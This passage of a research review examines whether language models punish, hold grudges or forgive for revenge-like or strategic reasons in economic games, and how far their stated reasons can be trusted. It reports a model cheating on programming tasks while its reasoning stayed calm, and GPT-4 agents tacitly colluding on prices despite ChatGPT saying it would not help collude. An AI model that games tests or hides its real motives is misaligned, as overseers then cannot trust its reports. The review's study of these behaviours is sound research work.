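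Teo takes the near-zero correlations in the last column as a sign that the models did not retaliate. However, the punishment prompt he prints lists only what everyone contributed in the current round, not whether anyone has punished the model before, and his sample histories record contributions and earnings but no penalties. A model can't retaliate for a punishment it hasn't been told about, so the correlations would probably look much the same whether or not the models were inclined to take revenge.

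Bin Tareaf's models played a similar game. In the median model, at least one player paid to punish in 97% of runs. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishing. A strategic player should stop using a punishment that keeps failing, but the models may have kept punishing because they did not learn from earlier rounds. Falling contributions also give players more free-riding to punish.

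Two of Bin Tareaf's models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never bought any punishment. This doesn't show that they are forgiving, because they never played with a free-rider. Every copy of Qwen3-14B contributed half of its points and every copy of Qwen3-8B contributed everything, with or without the punishment option.

Punishment can also stop once it has worked. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a single run in which contributions without punishment fell from 46% to zero over five rounds. With punishment available, they rose from 49% to 56% after the first round and stayed there, although nobody punished again. A strategic player would stop at that point, but an avenger might too if nobody committed a new offence, and one run is too little to establish a pattern.

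*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports a comparable game in which DeepSeek-V3 called a punishment a "worthwhile investment" in cooperation. The target had contributed 10 tokens, while the others had contributed 12 to 15. Madmoun and Lahlou think the model applied a rule too rigidly, because it didn't consider whether such a small difference justified the cost. Even a misguided punishment can have a strategic aim as long as more rounds remain.

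### Models that ignore the last round

An announced last round should remove that aim, but only if the model takes the announcement into account. Teo tested this with contributions, telling the models that they were in the final round, when contributing can no longer encourage others to contribute. The largest model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature setting except one, which Teo treats as noise.

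The same model did respond to a general description of the game's length. It contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game was fixed at ten rounds. The smaller models showed no such difference. Teo concludes that the largest model associates open-ended games with cooperation, but does not work out what its position in a particular game implies.

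Suppose that such a model punishes 60% of cheats in every round, including the tenth and last. The last-round punishments can't achieve anything, but that alone doesn't show that they are vengeful. If the model treats round ten exactly like round five, it may be punishing for the same reason in both, and in round five that reason could have been strategic. The experimenter would then have removed the benefit of punishing without changing anything that affects the model's decision. To infer a revenge-like motive, we need evidence that the model recognised that punishment had become useless and punished anyway.

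Teo did not report whether the models punished differently in an announced last round, and a model might ignore the announcement when contributing but not when punishing. His result is still a reason to check whether a model has understood the announcement before interpreting any last-round punishment.

Other models do change their play at the end. Teo points out that the larger models in Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) defect in the last round of games with a known length. In Yao and colleagues' production game, Google's Gemini Pro ended with an output of 5.25, the amount that maximised its own profit. It gave up no profit to harm its opponent, but the opponent had done little to provoke it in that run.

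A model that changes its behaviour in the last round doesn't necessarily understand why the last round matters. Bin Tareaf altered the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more than defecting, yet three of the ten models he could assess still defected in the last round. They seem to have learned that players defect at the end of such games without learning why. A model could stop punishing in the last round out of the same habit, so stopping doesn't prove that its motive was strategic.

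Similar doubts apply to games that last only one round. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), chatbots from late 2023 and early 2024 played a trust game either once or repeatedly. Players who expect more rounds have more reason to trust each other. ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more points in the repeated game, but Google's Bard did not. An experimenter who tells a model that it will never meet its partner again should therefore first check that this information affects the model's other choices, and that the effect disappears when the payoffs no longer justify it.

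### Newer models and hidden punishment

Many of these results come from old models. GPT-3.5 dates from the first years of ChatGPT, and GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen 2.5 all came out in 2024. Even Teo's and Bin Tareaf's studies, both published in 2026, tested small models from earlier years. No published study appears to have run Li and Shirado's victim and onlooker games, or Liu and colleagues' one-round game, on a model released in 2026. Results differ so much between models released within months of each other that we can't assume newer ones behave the same way.

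No one appears to have compared open and hidden punishment in a language model either. In Teo's prompt, the players "will not know who punished them", but this hides only the punisher's identity, so a player who loses tokens may still contribute more next time.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. In June 2026, the researchers tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in groups of five that contributed to a common fund for 20 rounds. One player, the manager, could pay to punish the others. The experimenters either announced the punishments to the whole group, told only the punished player, or gave that player no explanation for the lost tokens.

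Even in the most secretive version, the punished player could see the loss and might guess the reason, so the punishment could still deter. Seyedin and colleagues measured how often players broke their promises about contributing, not how willing managers were to punish. GPT-4o, for example, broke none of its promises when everyone could see the punishments and 2.4% when the punished player received no explanation. Such small differences are uncertain with only five trials of each version.

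A version that tested managers would have to hide the loss itself, as Crockett and colleagues did with people, and record how much the manager spent. The manager would also need to know before deciding that the loss would be hidden. Seyedin and colleagues told every player to maximise its own earnings, so a manager who paid for a punishment that nobody could notice would be acting against both its instructions and its interests.

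## What do grudges and forgiveness in repeated games reveal?

Much of the evidence on how models treat a partner who has wronged them comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defecting always scores more than cooperating in any single round, so defecting in reply to a defection is much weaker evidence of a revenge-like motive than giving up 6 points to remove 30 from a cheat.

A grudge here means that a model keeps defecting after its partner has stopped. If the partner never retaliates, the grudge earns the model points, so self-interest is enough to explain it. A grudge can reveal more when it provokes a partner who was willing to cooperate into defecting, because the model then loses points by it.

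### "Grudge-holders" and the last round

The largest set of results comes from Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models and 38 games. The models played against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and 16 of them, mostly cheaper ones, also played against each other. Affonso told the models in the prompts how many rounds each game would last. For ten games about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated just after its partner cooperated and just after its partner defected. The table shows these rates for seven models, along with their overall cooperation rates in the last two rounds of ten-round games.

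| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

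Affonso calls a model a "grudge-holder" if it cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 3% of the time after a defection. Affonso gives this label to the three Gemini 3 models. GPT-4.1 also meets both conditions, but Affonso groups it with the Claude models as a "strict reciprocator".

The models that meet these conditions also reduce cooperation most sharply in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro went from cooperating in 54% of games in round 9 to none in round 10, and GPT-4.1's cooperation fell almost as far. Affonso gives no round-by-round figures for Gemini 3 Flash but describes the same collapse. These models seem to have cooperated for the sake of later rounds and stopped when none were left. If so, their retaliation is probably strategic too.

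This evidence is only suggestive, because the last round of a prisoner's dilemma can't test for revenge. Both a vengeful player and a selfish one would defect against a partner who had cheated. To find out whether Gemini 3 Pro's retaliation also depends on the future, an experimenter would have to give it a way to punish its partner in round 10 that also lowers its own score.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, when cooperating could no longer benefit it. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not have taken into account that its partner couldn't retaliate after the last round. In either case, future rounds seem to affect its choices less than Gemini's, so it might also keep retaliating when retaliation has no use. The published last-round figures don't separate partners who had just cooperated from partners who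 had just defected, so they can't show whether it does.

Affonso ran only one trial of each combination of game and opponent for the nine most advanced models, which include Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference in the last round is too large to attribute to chance, at about 41 of 72 games for Opus 4.6 and none of 61 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the same two models differ little in forgiveness, at about 8 of 179 rounds and 5 of 181, and a gap of three rounds is weak evidence that one holds grudges and the other doesn't. The figure for Gemini 3 Flash is more reliable because it comes from five trials of each combination and 1,875 opportunities to forgive, of which the model took about six.

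Even a reliable figure of 0.3% would not show that a model holds grudges. Affonso describes the pattern as consistent with grim trigger, but the measure covers only the model's move immediately after a defection. Suppose a partner defects in round 3 of 10 and cooperates in all the others. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect in round 4, the only round that follows a defection, so both have a forgiveness rate of zero. From round 5 on, tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger keeps defecting. Tit-for-tat therefore cooperates after all eight of the partner's cooperative moves in rounds 1 to 9, while grim trigger cooperates after only two.

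A long grudge would therefore make a model cooperate less often even after its partner has cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash cooperates in 83.6% of the rounds that follow a partner's cooperation. About one in nine of these rounds is the last one, where the Gemini 3 models defect regardless, so a tit-for-tat player that also defected in the last round would cooperate in about 89% of them. Long grudges could explain only the remaining difference of about five percentage points, although many of the model's partners may never have given it a reason to hold one.

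The partners also matter because some of Affonso's fixed strategies defect in every round, and forgiving them only loses points. The forgiveness rate is misleading on its own. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 1% of rounds after a defection, but it hardly cooperated after anything else either.

### The partner who defected once

The best-known example of an unforgiving model is GPT-4, released in 2023. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had it play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. One partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in every later round. It remained reluctant to forgive when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, changed the cover story or made the game longer.

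This punishment was far larger than deterrence required. The partner gained 2 points by defecting once. It would have earned 82 points if GPT-4 had forgiven it immediately, but it ended with 10, a loss of 72. A single round in which GPT-4 defected while the partner cooperated would have taken away 8 points, which is already more than the partner gained and 64 fewer than it lost.

But GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting, compared with the 72 it would have earned by cooperating from round 2 onwards, because the partner kept cooperating however often GPT-4 defected. A player with no interest in harming anyone could therefore have played the same way.

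Akata and colleagues also told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, including the first, before the other player had defected. This looks like exploitation of a partner it knew would not retaliate. When they told it instead that players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again after the defection. A strategic player should forgive more when errors are possible, but a vengeful player might also forgive a defection it believed was an accident.

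Simple greed doesn't explain why GPT-4 exploited only the partner who had defected first. It never defected against a partner who cooperated in every round, even though it could have earned more by defecting. The offence itself might have mattered to GPT-4. It might also have learned from its first retaliation that one partner would put up with being exploited, and it never tested the other.

An experimenter could remove this ambiguity by having the partner return to cooperation but defect whenever GPT-4 defects. GPT-4 would then lose points over the remaining rounds by continuing the grudge. If it still refused to cooperate, self-interest would be a much poorer explanation, although GPT-4 might still distrust the partner.

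### Proportion, escalation and stopping

The length and timing of a punishment can be more informative than the fact that it happened. The table shows the behaviour expected of a strategic player and a vengeful one, and explains why the vengeful pattern can appear without any wish for revenge.

| What happens | Strategic player | Vengeful player | What else could explain the vengeful pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
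| The offence is more harmful but no more profitable | punishes no more than before | punishes more | the harm shows that the partner is dangerous |
| The partner keeps offending | may escalate, then stops trying to reform it | may keep escalating | continued defection is also self-protection |
| The partner reforms | stops once the reform is believable | may continue | the partner lets itself be exploited |
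| The partner apologises, but its future conduct is already fixed | ignores the apology | may relent | the model follows a habit of accepting apologies |

The first row separates the offender's gain, which deterrence depends on, from the victim's loss, which revenge is more likely to depend on. The two usually rise together. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, both are fixed whenever a player defects on a cooperator, so the results can't show which one a model responds to. An experimenter would have to change one payoff at a time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, lowering the 0 to −10 makes being cheated far worse without increasing the gain from cheating. A longer grudge after this change would be hard to justify as deterrence, but it might still be justified as caution, since trusting the partner again would now be riskier.

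In the production game that Yao and colleagues used, an agent can choose how strongly to retaliate. The two producers' combined profit is highest when each makes 3.75. After the opponent overproduced in round 6 and Gemini Pro retaliated, the experimenters cut the opponent's output to 2.5 in round 7. Gemini Pro immediately returned to the cooperative level of 3.75. Its most profitable choice would have been 6.25, so it gave up about 6 of a possible 39 points of profit.

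We would expect a player who wanted to restore cooperation to stop this quickly. The result is evidence against an unlimited grudge and against the kind of opportunism that could explain GPT-4's behaviour. But the opponent had stopped offending and also, in effect, compensated the agent by producing less than its share, so an agent seeking proportionate revenge might have stopped too. The result also comes from a single illustrative run.

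Researchers have paid less attention to escalation. A strategic player may punish a second offence more harshly because the first punishment was too weak, but it should give up on reforming a partner who doesn't respond. To recognise escalation in a prisoner's dilemma, we would have to count the rounds of punishment after each successive offence. Affonso's fixed opponents defect in many patterns, so the public dataset might show whether models escalate, but the published rates pool all the patterns.

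### Apology and compensation

An apology can help a strategic victim predict the offender's next move, and it may also soften a vengeful victim. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested how four recent models respond to apologies. They paired each model with a copy of itself and told both copies how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and saw the other's decision before choosing its next move.

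In a second experiment, a player who apologised could also offer compensation by taking over part of the victim's penalty. The game used penalties instead of points, and a player who defected on a cooperator got 0 while the victim got 10. The table covers only cases in which one player had exploited the other.

| Model | Victims who cooperated after an apology (first experiment) | Offenders who paid compensation | Victims who cooperated after compensation |
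|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 14 of 30 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that held grudges in Affonso's games, cooperated after 0.4% of defections there and after 46% in this experiment. Affonso's games had an announced end and no messages, and the partners often followed fixed strategies and would never reform. In this experiment, the offender had nearly always apologised and the prompt described the game as repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro's unwillingness to forgive therefore seems to depend on the kind of game rather than being a settled trait. GPT-5.5 also behaves very differently from GPT-4, which never cooperated again after one defection, although no one has given GPT-5.5 the same test.

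Compensation seems to have made GPT-5.5 and Gemini more forgiving, since every victim who received it cooperated. A strategic victim would have reason to cooperate, because an offender who accepts a penalty gives better evidence of good intentions than one who only writes an apology. But Gemini's offenders took on an average of 5 of the victim's 10 penalty points, which left the two players exactly equal. Strategy, a concern for equality and revenge therefore predict the same response, since this outcome would have satisfied a victim who cared only about equality and might have satisfied an avenger, who had seen the offender suffer half of the harm.

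Only one of Mistral's 30 victims cooperated, although all of them received compensation, averaging 3.5 points. That looks much more vindictive, but resentment probably wasn't the reason, because Mistral's other choices suggest that it didn't keep track of who had wronged whom. In the first experiment, its victims always apologised for having been exploited. In the 30 trials that showed no earlier history, both players apologised and then defected.

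Some models also confused cooperating with defecting. Ufeoshi and colleagues quote a message in which Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defecting. A victim who follows such a proposal defects, and so appears to reject the apology while trying to accept it. An experimenter can check for this confusion by asking each model, in separate runs, which option would help the partner.

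We can't tell from these comparisons what effect an apology has, because the offenders chose whether to apologise. Claude's victims cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% without one, but offenders may have apologised more readily when both players were already inclined to cooperate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every exploitation, which leaves too few cases without an apology for a comparison. Among Claude's offenders, compensation was associated with less mutual cooperation (21%, compared with 56% after an apology alone), which would be odd if victims had simply been demanding repayment.

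A better experiment would assign apologies at random and fix the offender's future moves in advance. If the victim knows that an apology predicts nothing about those moves, any effect the apology has must come from something other than strategy.

### When models remember more

A player can hold a grudge only while it remembers the offence. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many earlier rounds seven downloadable models could see, from none to the last 80. Two or three copies of the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. The researchers prompted the models to maximise their long-term total and told them that each round had about a 99% chance of being followed by another.

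In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95% or more regardless of how much history was visible. In the other 18, it fell as the visible history grew longer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when two earlier rounds were visible, and in 21% when 80 were. The loss of cooperation also lowered the models' own scores. In a trust game, the average score of Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 8.59 to 5.19. When the future matters this much, and with the payoffs used earlier, two rounds of mutual defection are more than enough to deter defection, so a breakdown lasting hundreds of rounds is hard to defend as deterrence.

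To find out whether the cause was the length of the history or its content, Liu, Li and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Most models then cooperated much more. In another test, they paired two copies of a model, one that could see two rounds and one that could see 80. The copy with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Meta's Llama-4-Scout. The models were evidently responding to old defections that they would not have seen with a shorter memory.

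A model may defect for at least three reasons. It may resent the partner's earlier defections, or treat them as evidence that the partner can't be trusted. It may also just continue the pattern, since a page full of defections makes another defection the most likely next entry. An experimenter could test for pattern-copying by telling the model that the 80 rounds were played by two strangers and that it is about to meet a new partner. If the model still defects, it is probably copying the pattern, because the strangers' history gives it no reason to resent or distrust the new partner.

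To test whether the models were becoming more vindictive, Liu, Li and colleagues counted words in the models' reasoning. Defensive terms such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common with a long history as with a short one, but cooperative terms such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the models lose sight of the benefits of cooperation. These counts don't support a growing wish for revenge, but they aren't strong evidence against one either, because "risk" expresses fear more than resentment and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its choice.

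Two interventions also point towards a failure of planning. The first was to remove the written reasoning, which often restored cooperation. In the game where reasoning most reduced its cooperation, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds visible cooperated only 7% of the time with reasoning and every time without reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning gives a model space to list past defections, which makes another defection easier to justify. The second was to train Mistral-7B on samples of reasoning about the long run, all from one game. Its cooperation with 80 rounds visible rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. However, 98% of the samples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate without learning to plan.

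In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt, reminding Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. The model's partners followed either generous strategies or extortionate ones, which are designed to exploit a player who cooperates. The model cooperated more with the generous partners, by 53 percentage points without the reminder and 80 points with it. With the reminder, it still retaliated sharply after being exploited. So the reminder to consider the long run made the model more selective, as it would a strategic player, without making it forgive everyone.

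A lack of retaliation also needs careful interpretation, because it isn't necessarily forgiveness. Llama-3.1-8B, which does not reason at length, cooperated 28 percentage points more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this kind of behaviour passive compliance.

### Inferring a strategy from a list of moves

Some researchers look beyond cooperation rates and try to work out which rule a model is following. Showing that a model plays tit-for-tat, for instance, would tell us that its retaliation ends once the partner cooperates again. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,000 ten-move sequences from five commercial models with four standard rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and repeat a move after a good result but change it after a bad one.

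Most of the sequences matched none of the four rules, so a trained classifier chose the closest one. The classifier produced 94.6% of the tit-for-tat labels. Han and colleagues therefore treat the labels as resemblances. Grim trigger was not among the rules, so a model that never forgave a defection would have received some other label. Several rules also often produce the same moves. For example, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation make identical moves against a partner who never defects.

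The same experiment multiplied all the payoffs by a constant, from 0.01 to 1,000. This does not change which strategies are worthwhile, but Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%. A model that seems forgiving when the penalties are 2 and 6 might seem unforgiving when they are 0.02 and 0.06, so experimenters should measure grudges at several scales.

Yao and colleagues estimated an agent's motives as numbers instead of matching its behaviour to a rule. θ measures concern for the opponent's profit, and γ measures retaliation by penalising differences in output. After the opponent overproduced, they found θ = 0 and γ = 1. But they estimated both numbers from one choice, and their equation for that round reduces to γ = 1 + 9θ, so θ = 0.1 with γ = 1.9 fits just as well. They got a single answer by assuming that the betrayal had ended all concern for the opponent, which sets θ to 0.

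For the next round, when the opponent made amends, the reported values of θ = 1 and γ = 0 don't satisfy the paper's own equation, which requires θ = 2 if γ is 0, or γ = 2 if θ is 1. The second solution would mean that the supposed tendency to punish had doubled just as the agent became generous. This is possible because γ pulls the agent's output towards the opponent's, raising it when the opponent produces too much and lowering it when the opponent produces too little. It therefore measures a preference for matching the opponent more than a wish to harm it.

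To estimate such numbers properly, an experimenter would need many choices from the same agent, with the opponent's output and the agent's costs varying independently. The agent's previous move should also vary, because Han and colleagues found that a model's next move generally depended more on what it had done in the previous round than on what its partner had done. A model that defects five times in a row after one offence may therefore be repeating its previous move. The experimenter could measure how much of an apparent grudge comes from the offence by replacing the model's earlier moves in the record and leaving the partner's offence in place.

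## What can a model's stated reasons and internal states show?

A language model's moves often fit several motives, but researchers can usually gather other evidence. They can ask the model to explain each choice, and many recent models write a reasoning trace, which is text produced while working towards a decision. A model that removes points from a cheat may have written about the next round or about what the cheat deserves. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also measure and alter the activity that leads to its answer.

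### Agents that explain their choices

A pricing experiment provides some of the most useful evidence about stated reasons. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention retaliation or collusion. In each period, the agent also wrote plans that it could read in the next. The agents soon settled on prices well above the competitive level.

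The reason given in some of the plans was that cutting prices might start a price war. A firm that undercuts its competitor gains sales now but loses profit later if the competitor responds with its own cuts. The agents did respond this way, though mildly. Under one set of instructions, an agent lowered its price by about 0.10 on average in the period after its competitor lowered its price by 1. Under a second set, which included the fact that lower prices increase sales, the agent lowered its price by only about 0.02. Agents with the first set also wrote about price wars more often and charged higher prices.

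However, this reason rarely appeared in the agents' plans. Of the 88,419 sentences in them, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. A reader who took the plans at face value could conclude that price wars hardly mattered to the agents.

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected a short rationale for each of the nearly 32,000 moves that language models made in their prisoner's dilemma tournaments. They had two language models label a random tenth of these rationales by whether they mentioned how long the match might last and whether they discussed the opponent's likely strategy. Google's Gemini agents mentioned the length of the match in 94% of their sampled rationales, and OpenAI's agents did so in 76% of theirs.

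After an opponent defected, OpenAI's agents retaliated 76% of the time if their rationale was labelled as discussing the opponent's strategy, and never if it wasn't. For Gemini, the figures were 97% and 85%. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reach their decisions by writing the rationales. But only about 23 of the OpenAI rationales that followed a defection didn't discuss the opponent's strategy. One of the labelling models also counted any reasoning based on the opponent's past moves as a discussion of strategy, and a rationale for retaliating will almost always mention the defection.

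One of Gemini's mistakes is more informative. In the tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini almost always defected. It mentioned the length of the match and still cooperated in only one sampled rationale, where it miscalculated the average length as four rounds instead of 1.33. Cooperating is a sensible way to start a four-round match, which suggests that the written calculation influenced the decision. However, Gemini may have been going to cooperate anyway and produced a figure that justified it.

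Traces can also show that a model has misunderstood the game. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025), models played ten rounds of a trust game with a receiver programmed to return a fixed share of what it got. When told to maximise profit, OpenAI's o1-mini sent nothing, even to a receiver that would have returned everything. In an excerpt from its reasoning, it analysed the incentives of "this one-shot game", although the prompt stated how many rounds remained. A similar error could explain some apparent revenge. If a model punishes a cheat in the last round and its trace discusses rounds still to come, it has probably missed that no more rounds will follow.

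### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it describes what produced the answer. One common test is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark favouring one of the options, and look for cases where the hint changes the model's answer. Faithful reasoning would mention the hint, but models often leave it out and give other reasons for the answer. Fish and colleagues cite research on this problem, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), as a reason not to take a model's explanations at face value.

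Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a more direct demonstration. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks it could pass only by cheating. They then used a technique called steering to strengthen a pattern of internal activity they had linked to desperation. The model cheated more often, but in some cases its reasoning was still calm and methodical and showed no trace of the steering. When they instead weakened a pattern linked to calm, cheating rose by a similar amount and the text filled with capital letters and outbursts.

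The tone of a trace is therefore a poor guide to what caused the behaviour. A model may write a measured paragraph about deterrence when something else led it to punish, because deterrence is a respectable reason for hurting someone and developers train models to produce answers that people approve of. Crockett and colleagues' experiment with secret punishment showed that people's own explanations can be just as misleading.

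Angry words are no more reliable. A model trained on stories of people getting even may write "They deserve it" because the phrase suits the scene, whether or not the thought affects how many points the model removes. Asking the model how it feels doesn't solve the problem, because the question can increase punishment, as it did in *Outraged AI*.

An experimenter also cannot rely on asking a model in advance what it would do. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with competitors, it replied that it would not. Yet agents running on GPT-4, from the same model family, kept prices high without communicating. ChatGPT's answer may have been accurate about explicit agreements, but it would have given a seller little idea of what the agents would do.

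### Changing the game, or changing the reason

We can test a model's stated reason by checking whether it predicts what the model does when the game changes. If a model writes that it is punishing a partner so that the partner will cooperate next time, it should stop punishing when it learns that there will be no next time. If it writes that cheats deserve to lose points, it should continue. An experimenter can record these predictions and then run the changed game on the same model.

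Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments are a rough version of this test, because the chance of a match ending varied between tournaments. The table shows how often each agent cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's many references to the length of the match correctly suggest that it would cooperate less in shorter matches. GPT-4o mini's stated concern for the future, however, had no sensible connection with how long the match was likely to last. In one rationale, it noted the 75% chance that the match would end and then cooperated to build trust.

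We can't tell why Gemini retaliates, even from its success. In the shortest matches it defected from the start, so it made no separate decision to punish.

Fish and colleagues made a comparable change to their pricing game by telling the agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. An agent that gives less weight to later profit has less reason to avoid a price war, so it should be more willing to undercut its competitor. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 under otherwise similar instructions, and the agents' plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars. A small change in price would have been reasonable, since the instruction didn't specify how much less later profit was worth, but concern about price wars should have fallen. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down,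 led the model to focus on it.

The second kind of test keeps the game the same and changes the reason. Fish and colleagues developed a method for this called implantation. They reset each of their 42 main runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs, or about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When they implanted sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices were 0.038 lower. They erased the notes in both cases, so the opposite effects must have come from the sentences.

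The price-war sentences had a larger effect in runs where the original instructions had encouraged undercutting (0.058, versus 0.020 in the other runs). Fish and colleagues infer that the agents in the other runs were already inclined to avoid price wars, though they seldom wrote about them. If so, a reason can influence a model's choices without appearing in its text.

But every implanted price-war sentence combined a reason with advice. One recommended avoiding drastic price cuts so as not to risk a price war. An agent could have followed the advice and ignored the reason. An experimenter could check this by giving the same advice with a different reason, such as customers disliking sudden price changes. Even if the reason mattered, it would explain why the agents avoided provoking retaliation, not why they retaliated themselves.

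An experimenter could adapt implantation to test for revenge. Suppose a partner has cheated a model, and the model has written most of its reasoning but has not yet chosen whether to punish. The experimenter adds a sentence to the reasoning, in some runs about teaching the partner to cooperate and in others about the partner deserving to lose points. The model then learns that the punishment would be secret and that the game is over. If it punishes in 20% of runs with the first sentence and 80% with the second, the reason affects its choice. If it punishes in 80% of both, the sentence probably makes no difference. A positive result would still only show that the model can act on a vengeful reason that has been added to its reasoning. To find out whether such a reason led to punishment in ordinary runs, the experimenter would also have to remove it from reasoning where the model had written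 it unprompted, and see whether the model punishes less often.

### Using a model to judge another model's motive

Researchers with thousands of transcripts to read often have a language model read and label them, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did. Their labelling models disagreed about what counted as discussing an opponent's strategy, which is a fairly factual question. Labelling motives is harder, and there is evidence that models approach it differently from people.

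*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that his colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Depending on the version, he keeps quiet or reports them to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, 201 people explained in their own words why he acted that way. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version.

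Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. The model did so in 0% to 1% of its completions. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair, it was at most 7%, so the grudge itself accounted for most of the increase. The model could evidently attribute malice but almost never did so without an explicit reason.

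The model may have recognised the possibility of malice and left it out, perhaps because its training discouraged such accusations. Wu and Shi tested this explanation with a similar story about a doctor, Bauer, who discovers that a colleague is billing for treatment he never provided. The model rated how far various motives explained Bauer's behaviour, and Wu and Shi compared its ratings with measurements of its internal activity.

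Wu and Shi made these measurements with probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether some property is present. They trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They then applied the probes just before the model gave its rating. On their scale, 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite.

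| Motive, when Bauer reports inside the clinic | Probe reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

The probe reading for intent to harm was almost as low as the model's rating, and the difference was within the margin of error. The probe could detect malice, since its reading rose to about 1 when the story stated that Bauer wanted to harm his colleague. Wu and Shi therefore found no sign that the model was hiding a suspicion of malice. The model's ratings of Bauer's duty and concern for others, however, were much higher than the probe readings.

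Wu and Shi also steered the model by adding the difference between its average internal activity on malicious texts and on texts about duty. When they added 88% of this difference, the model's average rating for intent to harm matched the human average. But its ratings for self-interest and concern for others also rose, so the change wasn't specific to malice.

These results concern the motives Gemma attributes to people, so they don't show whether it would take revenge itself or describe its own motives honestly. The human answers can't be treated as correct either, because the stories don't establish why Stephan or Bauer acted. People may have been too suspicious, and the model's more charitable reading may have been right.

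However, the results matter a great deal for anyone who uses a model to judge transcripts. A judge like Gemma may overlook revenge in a transcript that records a punishment but not the history behind it. When the transcript includes the offence, as a full record of retaliation always does, the judge may instead infer revenge from a stated grievance alone, even if the agent punished only to secure future cooperation.

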